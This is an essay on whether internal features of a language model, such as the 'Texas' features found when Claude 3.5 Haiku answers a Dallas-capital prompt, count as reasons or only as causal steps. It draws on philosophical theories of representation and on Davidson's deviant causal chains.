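# How to tell whether an internal feature serves as a reason or is only a causal step

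## Reasons, causes and the steps in between

In the philosophy of action, a person's reason for doing something is the consideration in light of which she does it. The firing of particular neurons also affects what she does, but we don't count it among her reasons. The same distinction now comes up for artificial neural networks, because researchers can find internal states between a network's input and output, label them ("Texas", "rabbit"), and change them to see what happens. Some of these states look like considerations on which the network acts, while others may only be causal steps.

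*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and answered "Austin". The prompt does not mention Texas, and the model wrote out no steps before answering. Yet a group of "Texas" features became active, and when the researchers replaced them with "California" features, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A person who said "Austin" might well explain, "because Dallas is in Texas". Was Texas also the model's reason, or only a step on the way to the answer?

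### Some terms

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. If a model answers a two-step question in a single forward pass, it writes no reasoning before the answer, so any intermediate step must happen inside the network.

The network consists of layers and keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. According to *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, each layer reads this list and adds its own contribution without overwriting what was there. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* likens the stream to "the working memory of a forward pass". Multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position, and attention layers move information between positions, so something computed at the word "Dallas"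 can reach the end of the sentence, where the network has to produce the answer.

A feature is a pattern or direction in this activity that stands for, or tracks, something describable. Single neurons make poor features because most of them serve several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a second network, the "replacement model" described in *Circuit Tracing*, their companion methods paper. This network imitates the original's perceptron layers with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activates them. They then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

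An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's activity during a forward pass. Ablation removes a feature to see what is lost. A swap replaces one feature with another of the same kind, and the computation then runs on from there. Some interventions yield a number for how much a given piece of activity matters. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of multi-step questions, the researchers first run the model normally, then run it again with random noise added to the subject of the question. Finally they repeat the normal run with a single activation copied in from the noisy one. The effect of that activation is the probability it was contributing to the right answer:

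effect = P(right answer, normal run) − P(right answer, run with the copied activation)

### The Dallas experiment

The attribution graph suggested that the model did more to produce "Austin" than recall the ending of a sentence it had memorised in training, which Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), calls "regurgitating". "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated a group of features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, the "Texas" features and this second group raised the probability of "Austin". But the graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypassed Texas, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

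A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features in turn by forcing its activity to a negative multiple of the normal value. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features became inactive while the "say a capital" features stayed almost as active as before, and the model's top guesses were the wrong state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they inhibited "capital", the most likely next word was "Texas", at 66%.

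Then came the swaps. The researchers ran similar prompts about other cities, collected the features that played the part of "Texas" there, and put them into the Dallas prompt while inhibiting "Texas". Without any intervention, "Austin" had a probability of 98%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength of injection | New answer | Probability |
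|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Success in all five cases is impressive, especially in the Byzantine one, since a sentence about the state containing Dallas can hardly have made Constantinople a likely answer. For places that are not US states, however, the injection had to be four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may "fit" less naturally into this prompt's circuit. The intermediate step seems to suit US states better than places in general.

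The "Texas feature" is several features, each tied to its own sort of Texas-related text, which the researchers grouped by hand, though they fixed the groups and labels before they saw the results of the interventions. They chose the example because it worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they offer their cases as existence proofs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a later joint account by researchers from five organisations. In it, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the findings. They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show the steps by which the model got to Austin on this prompt, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts in general.

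Other work suggests that intermediate steps of this kind are real but far from universal. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) locates the unstated middle term at the fifth layer of a model trained on two-step questions, before the second step begins. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a result similar to the Dallas swap in a model that can process images. The model was given a Canadian flag and a question about which administrative division contains the country's capital, and changing the country-related components turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed when the question was about the code of an airport serving the capital. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about people's birth years when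 they had to answer without written steps. So a model may not represent an intermediate step such as "Texas" even when a question seems to require one.

In the Dallas case, the model represented "Texas" internally, and that representation affected the answer. Anthropic concludes from the swap that the model "is using the intermediate step to determine its answer". That seems right, but the swaps alone do not show that "Texas" is more than a causal waypoint, which is a state on the path from input to output whose content, if it has any, does not help explain the output. A telephone exchange, for example, connects a call to Austin when it receives the area code 512 and to Sacramento when it receives 916. Changing the code in transit redirects the call predictably, but the code is still only a causal waypoint, because the exchange has no reason for connecting the call to either city.

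### Three kinds of reason

"Reason" is ambiguous. Philosophers commonly distinguish normative from motivating reasons, and some add a third kind, reasons that merely explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out all three. An older version of the entry distinguishes them with an everyday example in which Jess goes to the hospital because her father is in intensive care.

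A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief. That Jess's father is in intensive care counts in favour of her going, and would do so even if she had not heard about it. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which someone acts. In Jess's case the same fact is both, but the two kinds of reason can differ. Suppose the hospital discharged her father an hour ago and nobody told her. His being in intensive care no longer favours the trip, but Jess still sets out in the light of that supposed fact. Other explanations of her trip cite no consideration of hers, such as that she always goes on Tuesdays or that she is a dutiful daughter. Either may be true and may help an outsider understand what she did, without being anything she saw in favour of going.

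People can be unaware of the merely explanatory reasons for what they do. In some psychological experiments, people choosing among identical items tend to take the one on the right, then justify the choice by claiming that the item is better. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the bias as explaining why the item seemed appealing, and the item's supposed superiority as the person's motivating reason. This is a better description than calling the position the "real reason", as psychologists sometimes do. The case is the nearest human counterpart to the worry about features, because changing the item's position would change the choice, but nobody treated the position as a reason for choosing it.

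For the language model, the interesting contrast is between motivating and merely explanatory reasons. Whether the consideration is a good one is a separate question, as the swap shows. After the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", nothing counted in favour of "Sacramento", since Dallas is not in California. If "Texas" carried the model's motivating reason before the swap, "California" presumably carried it afterwards, which put the model in the same position as Jess on her way to an empty bed.

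### Can a feature be a reason at all?

Many philosophers would object to the wording of the question "is the feature a reason?" They would say that Jess's reason is that her father is in intensive care, which is a fact about him or a proposition she believes, not a state of Jess. A feature is a state of a network, so on this view it can't be a reason.

The opposing view, psychologism, is that motivating reasons are mental states. It dominated the later twentieth century, largely because of Donald Davidson, who took reasons to be pairs of beliefs and desires that cause actions. Psychologism is appealing because a fact that Jess has never heard of cannot move her to act, which suggests that her reason is the mental state that moves her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologism is now a minority view.

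One argument against psychologism is that people making up their minds don't usually think about their own mental states. Jess thinks about her father and hardly at all about her own beliefs. If a man sees his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him, his conviction is his reason, but that case is unusual, and psychologism would make every case like it. A second argument, from Jonathan Dancy, is that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason has to be the sort of thing that could count in favour of an action. Facts can do that, and Dancy holds that a mental state cannot. Defenders of psychologism reply that it is enough if the content of the mental state matches a good reason. But this reply can easily turn into their opponents' view that the content is the reason.

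The opponents also face difficulties, mostly with people who act on mistaken beliefs. If reasons are facts, Jess has no reason when her father has already gone home, and the opponents must say that she acted on a merely apparent one. If reasons are propositions, which can be true or false, she did have a reason. But then her reason was that he was in intensive care, although he wasn't, and that sounds close to a contradiction.

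Psychologism still has defenders. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, considers Mary, who says that she is going to London because John is there. Freitag agrees that Mary is thinking about John and not about herself, but denies that the reason she gives is therefore a fact about John. On this account she is expressing a belief, which is her reason, and not reporting a connection between John's whereabouts and her trip. Freitag contrasts this with a case where Mary, after a lecture on neurophysiology, says "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired". The grammar is the same, but now she is reporting a cause. Defenders and opponents of psychologism can both accept this contrast between giving a reason and reporting a cause, which is what matters for "Texas".

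We can leave this dispute open by separating two meanings of "feature" that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. One is the vehicle, a component or direction inside the network. The other is the content, the thing in the world that the vehicle represents. If reasons are facts or propositions, a reason could only be found in the content, and the vehicle would put the system in touch with it. (Dancy calls a person's belief an "enabling condition" in this sense.) On the psychologistic view, the reason would be an internal state with that content. On either view, we can ask whether the feature carries the consideration in the light of which the system acts.

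A consideration must be something that can count in favour of an answer. The fact that the state in question is Texas could count in favour of answering "Austin", but Texas itself is a place, and a place does not count in favour of anything. Anthropic describes the model as activating features that represent "Dallas is in Texas", but the researchers identified a group of features for Texas-related text, which is less than a whole proposition. Perhaps the proposition exists only in the joint activity of "Texas", "state" and "Dallas". Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether and how models build representations of whole facts out of representations of things and properties. They say the same about the difference between believing something and intending to bring it about. A feature may therefore carry a consideration only as part of something larger, and saying that it carries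 one assumes some account of what makes an internal state a representation.

### Five tests

Five tests bear on the question, and a mere waypoint should fail at least some of them.

1. Swap the feature for another of the same kind, and see whether the output changes to match the new content.
2. Find out whether later stages combine the content with other information to compute a new answer, or only relay an answer that the network has already computed elsewhere.
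3. See whether the same feature does its work across many different tasks or only in one.
4. Change the system's goals or its other beliefs while the feature stays the same, and see whether the feature's effect on the output changes accordingly.
5. Ask the system what the feature represents, and check the report against the feature.

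## What makes an internal state a representation

A state can carry a consideration only if it has content, that is, if it represents something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. So before asking whether Texas was the model's reason, we have to ask whether the "Texas" features represent Texas or whether "Texas" is just a label that researchers gave them.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes an internal state a representation, mostly with animals and brains in mind. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports a near consensus that a representation is a state that stands in for something else, but no agreement on what standing in requires.

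### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, recalls being a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models. The researchers called the networks' internal nodes representations. When Ramsey asked what made the nodes representations, they often shrugged and replied "what else could they be doing".

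To meet what William Ramsey calls the job description challenge, a theory must say what a state does inside a system that makes it a representation there. The first chapter of his book, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains the point with a pump. Suppose a biologist calls some structure in an organism a pump and, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical. That answer describes a sponge, because a pump has to move material from one place to another. Likewise, anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to describe it doing something recognisably representational.

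Explaining where a state's content comes from does not by itself explain what makes the state serve as a representation. A compass needle gets its content from the way its position depends on magnetic north. It serves as a representation because people use it to find their way, and someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that. A brain or a network has no traveller inside to read its states. If we imagine a small reader there, we have to explain how it understands what it reads, but without one we may describe a role so undemanding that nearly every object fills it.

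Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience and neural network research relies on what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever reliably sets it off. But many things respond reliably to something without representing it. The immune system reacts to infections, to take Ward's example, and we don't say that its job is to represent them. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet. A state that X reliably causes and that reliably causes Y may be no more than a relay switch, and if we call all such states representations, the word means little more than "causally relevant".

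This is a problem for "Texas", because labelling features by the text that activates them applies the receptor notion. Even with the swaps, the evidence shows only that Texas-related text causes the state and that the state causes "Austin". The area code in the telephone exchange fits the same description.

Ward lists several philosophers who think Ramsey is too quick to conclude that receptors fail the challenge. Rupert, for example, argues that a theoretical term in science need not match our everyday notion of representation. *Representation Re-construed* keeps the receptor notion but adds the background condition that scientists ascribe such representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would explain why nobody ascribes them to guns. The condition is less helpful with language models, because whether "Texas" represents anything would then depend on whether researchers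 are willing to think of the model as something like an organism, which seems like the wrong test.

### Dretske: recruited because of what it indicates

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) contains the best-known attempt to say what representing adds to causing. Dretske wanted to show that a state's meaning can matter to what the state does. As a contrast, he describes a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. She may be singing a plea, but the meaning of the sounds "is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The same notes sung on nonsense syllables would break the glass too. The worry is that a feature's content might likewise be irrelevant to its effects.

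Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out Dretske's solution in stages. It starts with indication. One state of affairs indicates another if the two are strongly correlated, as a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. Dretske's own standard is strict. If C indicates F, then, given certain background conditions, the probability of F when C occurs is 1:

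P(F | C) = 1

Indication in this sense cannot be wrong, so it is not enough for representation, which allows for error. Indication is also very common. For example, a wide tree ring in a dry region may indicate a rainy year.

We can ask what triggered an event and, separately, why that trigger had the effect it did. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm afternoon. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and the motor started. This explanation gives the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat is wired to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the friend wants to let the dog out in warm weather. The structuring cause therefore explains why this internal state leads to this movement and not to some other.

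Dretske claims that what a state indicates can be part of a structuring cause. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. An internal state of the rat, C, indicates the light from the beginning, but at first C has no effect on the rat's paws. After enough rewards, C comes to cause pressing. This would not have happened if the food had not depended on the light. Dretske says that C has been "recruited" as a cause of the movement because it indicates the light, and that recruitment gives it the function of indicating the light. From then on C represents the light, and it can misrepresent, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

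Lockery and Stich checked this account against neurobiology and found that it fits quite well. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a touch on the siphon makes the animal withdraw its gill. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one siphon neuron with a shock to the tail, the connection from that neuron to the gill's motor neuron grows stronger, while the connection from an unpaired neuron does not. So an indicator can gain control of a movement because of what it is correlated with, through an ordinary neural mechanism.

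Training a language model is similar to this. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make the correct next token more probable. A state that is active in passages about Texas helps to predict "Austin" after "the capital is", so we expect training to strengthen the connection between them. The "Texas" features therefore raise the probability of "Austin" and not "Atlanta" partly because of what they were correlated with during training. The area code in the telephone exchange also has a structuring cause, but an engineer who knew what 512 stands for did that wiring, whereas nobody at Anthropic decided to connect these features to "Austin". On Dretske's account, then, "Texas" looks more like the rat's state than like the area code.

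Dretske's account doesn't fit networks perfectly, because his rat has its indicator before learning begins, whereas a network forms its features and their connections together, starting from random values. The account also faces three more serious objections.

Lockery and Stich object that Dretske's rule cannot settle exactly what a state represents. A bird that has eaten foul-tasting monarch butterflies learns to avoid them, and it also avoids viceroys, a harmless species that looks similar. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs, but also the larger class of monarchs and viceroys, and the smaller class of foul-tasting monarchs. The rule picks out the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned only from eating those. But suppose a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever while a light is on. By the same rule, the rat's state should represent only the rewarded flashes,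 which seems absurd. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong.

The "Texas" features raise the same difficulty. Georgia also has a town called Dallas. If someone there asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the "Texas" features become active, we would like to say that the model has misrepresented where the person is. To say so, we need a reason to think the features represent Texas and not "Texas, or any place with a town that shares its name with a Texan city".

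Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, raises a problem about timing. On Dretske's account, an internal state C represents a condition F only once it has the function of indicating F, and it gets that function by being recruited to cause a movement M. By then C already causes M, so the fact that C represents F cannot explain why C came to cause M. C was recruited because it indicated F earlier, before it represented anything. A defender can reply that when we mention the content, we are pointing to the earlier correlations that led to C's recruitment. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we should then mention content instead of the correlations. Other critics have also argued that the real structuring causes of behaviour differ markedly from Dretske's facts about meaning.

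If Ludwig is right, Dretske may still have told us which states are representations, but he has not shown that the content of those states explains what the states do. That would be a serious problem for our purposes, because the correlations in the training text would explain why the "Texas" features lead to "Austin", and the fact that the features represent Texas would be a by-product of the same history.

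Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief isn't tied to any one behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske explains why a state causes one type of movement, which leaves out most of what a belief can lead to. The "Texas" features are a small example of the problem. They don't have a single output either, since they led to the answer "Texas" when "capital" was inhibited. This makes the features a little more like a belief than the rat's state is, but it also means a theory built around one indicator and one movement is too simple for them.

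### Must a representation be free of its stimulus?

Many philosophers distinguish representations from relays by requiring that a representation be decoupled from any specific stimulus, so that it can function under varied conditions. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, argues against this requirement. He calls its supporters "chauvinists" and its opponents, himself included, "liberals". They disagree about cases like the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. If only light intensity triggers the change, chauvinists say the sensory signal is merely a relay, while liberals allow that it could also be a representation.

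Dretske supplied an argument for the chauvinists. Some brightly coloured frogs are so poisonous that a predator has no chance to learn from experience, so natural selection has to build in the avoidance of their colours. Suppose some of these predators end up in a place where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. The colours no longer carry information about poison, but the predators avoid the frogs as before. It seems to follow that the information was not controlling the behaviour. An animal that had learned to avoid the colours would usually unlearn the avoidance.

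Ganson accepts the facts but says that the information explains why avoidance succeeds rather than why it occurs. Suppose we measure success by the share of avoided frogs that are poisonous. As mimics replace poisonous frogs, this share falls, although the sensory signal still causes avoidance in the same way. Ganson's proposed test is to change what a state carries information about, keep its causal role the same, and see whether the behaviour becomes less successful. For example, some molluscs snap shut when a shadow falls on them. In a habitat without predators, the reflex works as before but produces only false alarms. Flower growers do something similar when they use artificial light to make plants bloom out of season.

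By this standard the firing pin is not a representation, since a gun can do what its designer intended without the pin carrying any information about its surroundings. A shade tree isn't one either. Someone may plant it because it makes afternoon shade on the porch more likely, but the tree produces the shade and doesn't supply information about it to anything.

The "Texas" group of features seems to meet a moderate version of the decoupling requirement, because it does not depend on any one sort of text, or even on the word "Texas". Ganson distinguishes decoupling from a stronger condition, being "detached", in which a state stands for something that is neither present nor the trigger of a recent experience. The group does not meet this condition, because the word "Dallas" had activated the features moments before.

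"Texas" would also pass Ganson's own test. A finished model's connections stay fixed while it answers questions, so in this respect it resembles the predators with built-in avoidance. If most people who mentioned Dallas began to mean the one in Georgia, the features would still lead to "Austin", and the answers would usually be wrong. But the telephone exchange behaves the same way. If callers began to dial 512 to reach people in Atlanta, the exchange would still connect them to Austin, and their calls would fail. Ganson proposes the test for biological senses, but its logic doesn't seem to exclude the area code.

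So the liberal view is easy to satisfy, and it gives states content by using that content to explain why behavior succeeds or fails. Motivating reasons must also explain why the agent acted. When Jess set out for the hospital after her father had gone home, what she believed explained why she went, as well as why the trip was wasted.

### Shea: relations that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds on Dretske but adds conditions that a simple relay fails. It starts from the things that representations are supposed to explain, which Shea calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

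- The system produces it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has stabilised it, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

The next part of Shea's account is an exploitable relation between an internal component and the world. The simplest such relation is a correlation that holds for a reason, so the system can rely on it. A component represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" part in explaining how the system performs its task functions by running an algorithm.

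Shea illustrates this with a toy vehicle that travels along a line to a charging point. One component correlates with the vehicle's position, another with the charging point's location, a third with the remaining distance and a fourth with the vehicle's velocity. These correlations directly explain how the vehicle reaches the charging point from different starting places. Its components also correlate with the intensity of the light reaching it, but an explanation based on light would also have to say that light intensity correlates with location. Cells in a frog's eye similarly respond to little black things, but that helps the frog only because little black things tend to be flies. The cells' correlation with flying food explains the frog's success directly, so that correlation determines what the cells represent.

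Describing an internal state by its content adds something to a list of physical causes when many inputs lead to that same state. A monkey can choose the larger of two collections on the basis of many visual patterns or sequences of sounds, and it can reach for it with many different movements. A list of physical causes treats these as separate cases, whereas an explanation in terms of number covers them all. Shea calls this "bridging". He agrees that we gain nothing by speaking of content in a rifle, because saying that the firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger would only relabel one link in a chain we already understand. The condition is not very demanding. A flower that uses both temperature and light to detect the evening might meet it, though one that closes in response to temperature alone does not.

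Among these accounts, Shea's seems to suit the "Texas" feature best. A model can produce the right capital in response to many wordings, and training has stabilised this ability. The attribution graph describes an algorithm in which the features for Texas and for "capital" play different parts. Shea also says that the correlations may develop while a system is being tuned, as they do in an artificial neural network, which removes one of the difficulties with Dretske's account. One of his worked examples is ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories. He argues that its hidden nodes represent individual objects, while its output represents categories. Ramsey generally denies that such networks have this kind of content.

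It is less clear what the "Texas" features represent. If a model is trained only to predict text, perhaps their correlation with passages about Texas explains its success most directly, and the place matters only because people who write about Texas are usually right about it. Texas would then be to the model roughly what the fly would be to a frog that was rewarded for catching black dots. But developers also train models like Claude on feedback about the quality of their answers, and if that feedback rewards true answers, there is a stronger case that the features represent the place itself. Shea accepts that content can remain indeterminate where a finer distinction would make no difference to the system. The distinction might make a difference here, because only a fact about the place would be the sort of reason that Jess or anyone else could give for answering "Austin".

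On Shea's account, a brain may not use the information that an observer can read out of it. In one case he cites, Katz and colleagues used a drug to knock out a brain signal widely thought to be important, and behaviour did not change. Finding that a feature correlates with Texas therefore doesn't establish that the system uses that information. Shea suggests also testing which correlation most improves the system's performance when strengthened and most harms it when weakened, though this test is fallible.

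In response to the soprano example, Shea compares content to the shape of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. Even if the molecules of the wood do all the pushing, the squareness still explains why the peg doesn't fit, as it would for a peg of any material. He leaves open whether content is itself a cause. I think that is reasonable for a theory of content, but not for a theory of acting for reasons, which has to address how the state brings the action about.

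### Maps and models

Ramsey thinks that some internal states do meet his challenge. In older computer models of the mind, symbols often serve as parts of an internal model of something, much as lines on a map stand for roads. The system learns about the thing by working on the model. On this view, relations among the parts of the model must match relations among the things modelled. Neuroscientists' favourite example is the cells in a rat's hippocampus that the animal uses to find its way around. Shea treats this kind of correspondence as a second exploitable relation, alongside correlation.

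Critics have replied that Ramsey's argument also applies to structural representations. They argue that some receptors meet even a demanding definition of structural representation. A receptor whose states vary in step with the states of the world has a structure that matches the world's, and the system relies on the match. For example, the heights of the mercury in a thermometer have the same order as the temperatures. If receptors are only causal mediators, then having a structure that matches the world does not make a state more than a mediator. One could conclude either that structural representations are not really representations or that some receptors are.

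To apply a structural account to "Texas", we would need to know whether the relations among the features for Texas, California and Georgia match relations among the states themselves, and whether the model uses those relations. The swaps are suggestive because the later stages treat these states as alternatives that can fill the same place. But area codes in a telephone exchange are interchangeable too, so interchangeability alone doesn't show that the relations match.

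### Do language models have representations?

Some philosophers have applied theories of this kind to language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein draw on studies of the networks' internals to argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and function-based theories. They conclude that the models have internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the models' behaviour comes partly from processing representations, rather than entirely from memorisation and a sort of statistical table look-up.

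These conclusions are plausible, and it helps that they don't depend on choosing one theory. The Dallas experiment supports the word "partly" because it found both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. But agreement among the theories is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them build on correlation and add a condition about use or history, so a trained network is likely to pass several for the same reasons.

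### Content without reasons

The theories that give "Texas" content also give content to many states that nobody would call a person's reasons. For example, cells in the visual system respond to edges at particular angles and help us recognise a cup. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Karen Neander's theory of content covers states like these but leaves aside the content of thoughts, beliefs and desires. The cells may well represent a vertical edge, and may even do so wrongly. But a woman who reaches for the cup does so because she wants coffee, and facts about edges are not among her reasons.

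Shea restricts his theory in a similar way. He sets aside cases in which content depends on consciousness, on a state's role in justifying beliefs, on its use in giving reasons to other people, or on a structure like that of sentences. He does not know whether his approach will extend to beliefs. Lockery and Stich are more pessimistic about Dretske's version, because beliefs are so specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe this of his mother, although they were the same woman. Any state that correlates with Jocasta also correlates with his mother, so correlation alone cannot distinguish the belief he had from the one he lacked.

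Grammar provides a case closer to language models. An English speaker immediately hears that "the child seems sleeping" is wrong. On a common view in linguistics, she has internal states that store the rules of her language, and these states explain her judgement partly through what they represent. Yet she may never have heard of the rule the sentence breaks, and she could not consider it, doubt it or use it to work out anything else. Stephen Stich calls such states subdoxastic, because they help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. The rule explains why she rejects the sentence, but it isn't her reason for rejecting it. The "Texas" features might also be subdoxastic, even if they represent Texas and the model says "Austin" because they do.

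## When a state causes an action as a reason

A state can represent something, fit an action and cause that action without being the reason for which the agent acted. Philosophers have argued about what else is needed since 1963, when Donald Davidson defended the view that reasons are causes in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Ten years later, he described a climber whose case shows that causing an action is not enough.

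### Davidson's challenge

In an example from Davidson, you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to spare him the pain, but you also want him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of what you did, but perhaps only one of them caused you to do it. Davidson adds that you may be wrong about which one did.

Davidson calls the pair of belief and desire behind an action its "primary reason". The desire can be any "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, even a sense of duty, and the belief is that this action is of that kind. The pair "rationalizes" the action, which means that it shows what the agent saw in it and not that the action was sensible. (A man might yield to a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.)

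But someone can have a want and a belief that favor an action, perform the action, and still act for another reason. Suppose a man wanted to lose weight, thought exercise would help, and exercised. According to Davidson, we can say he exercised because he wanted to lose weight only if this want and belief caused him to exercise.

Davidson argued that fitting an action into a familiar pattern isn't enough to explain it. Some of his opponents thought that reasons explain actions in just this way, with no need for causes. On their view, we understand why a driver approaching a turn raises his arm once we see the movement as signalling. Davidson replied that the driver may know that he should signal and how to do it, and so fit the pattern, but raise his arm for some other reason, perhaps to wave to a friend.

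Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Dallas question raises a similar problem. The route through "Texas" and the direct link from "Dallas" both favoured "Austin", much as two motives favoured poisoning Charles. The swaps are evidence that the Texas route affected the answer. If a state only had to have fitting content and a causal effect to serve as a reason, the swaps would be nearly enough to show that the "Texas" state did.

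### The climber

In 1963 Davidson still hoped to state in full the conditions for acting intentionally. By 1973 he had given up, largely because of the following case. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They give him a reason to let go and they cause him to let go, but he never chose to and did not do so for that reason.

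Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the agent. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the killing is intentional only if events follow roughly the course the killer worked out in his practical reasoning, from pulling the trigger to the bullet hitting the victim.

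Davidson says that may or may not deal with the pigs, but it doesn't help with the climber, whose causal chain goes wrong inside him. Adding a further step doesn't help either. Suppose the climber's want and belief made him want to loosen his hold, and this new want caused his hold to loosen. Nervousness could still have produced the effect at either step.

We should therefore be careful when interpreting attribution graphs. The graph for the Dallas prompt roughly follows the steps of a person's reasoning, so it comes close to meeting Armstrong's condition. A more detailed graph would add more links, but it wouldn't by itself show whether any of them was only a causal step, like the climber's nerves.

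Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil argues that this despair contains a valuable insight. Others have kept trying, and their proposals are useful even where they fall short of a definition.

### Acting through content

On Davidson's view, whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law of nature refers to newspapers, or probably even to hurricanes. Similarly, the law that connects a belief with an action may be a neurological one that doesn't refer to what the person believes. So the belief's content might play no part in causing the action, just as the meaning of a soprano's words plays no part when her singing shatters a glass.

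Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder try to close this gap by requiring that the attitudes cause the action in virtue of rationalizing it. Brewer (1995), in *Mental causation*, diagnoses the climber's case similarly. In Brewer's view, letting go depends on the belief and the desire, which provide a reason for it, but the fact that they provide a reason is "causally irrelevant".

This gives the right verdict, but the content of the climber's thoughts did matter in one way, since his hands would have stayed steady if he had been thinking about lunch. McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* uses an idea from Stephen Yablo to identify which part of the content mattered. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. We should say that the redness caused the peck, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle but not a blue one. A cause described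 at the right level of detail is "proportional" to its effect.

According to McDonnell, the thought of deliberately harming someone unnerved the climber, and the details about ropes and grips were incidental. If he had thought about pushing the man off a ledge instead, his hold would still have loosened. What he did therefore matched what he had in mind only by chance.

If proportionality applied to all causation, it would be false that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, because many other poisons would also have killed him. McDonnell avoids this awkward result by suggesting that a theory of action could require proportionality without applying it to causes in general.

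Another difficulty is that flukes can be specific. A climber might be able to think calmly about every other way of harming people but, since an old accident, be unable to think about letting go of a rope without his fingers going weak. Only that thought would have loosened his hold, so the cause seems proportional to the effect, but the thought still isn't his reason for letting go. To be his reason, it would have to loosen his hold by showing him something in favour of loosening it. Arpaly and Schroeder's condition requires this, but we still need a way to recognise when a thought meets it.

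### Manifesting a disposition

John Hyman's *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) proposes a different solution, which treats desires as dispositions. It attributes the long dispute over reasons and causes partly to both sides' adherence to Hume's view of causation. As *Reasons, Causes, Dispositions, and First-Person Authority* explains, Hume's view makes causation a law-governed relation between events, whereas Hyman holds that dispositions can be causal factors too.

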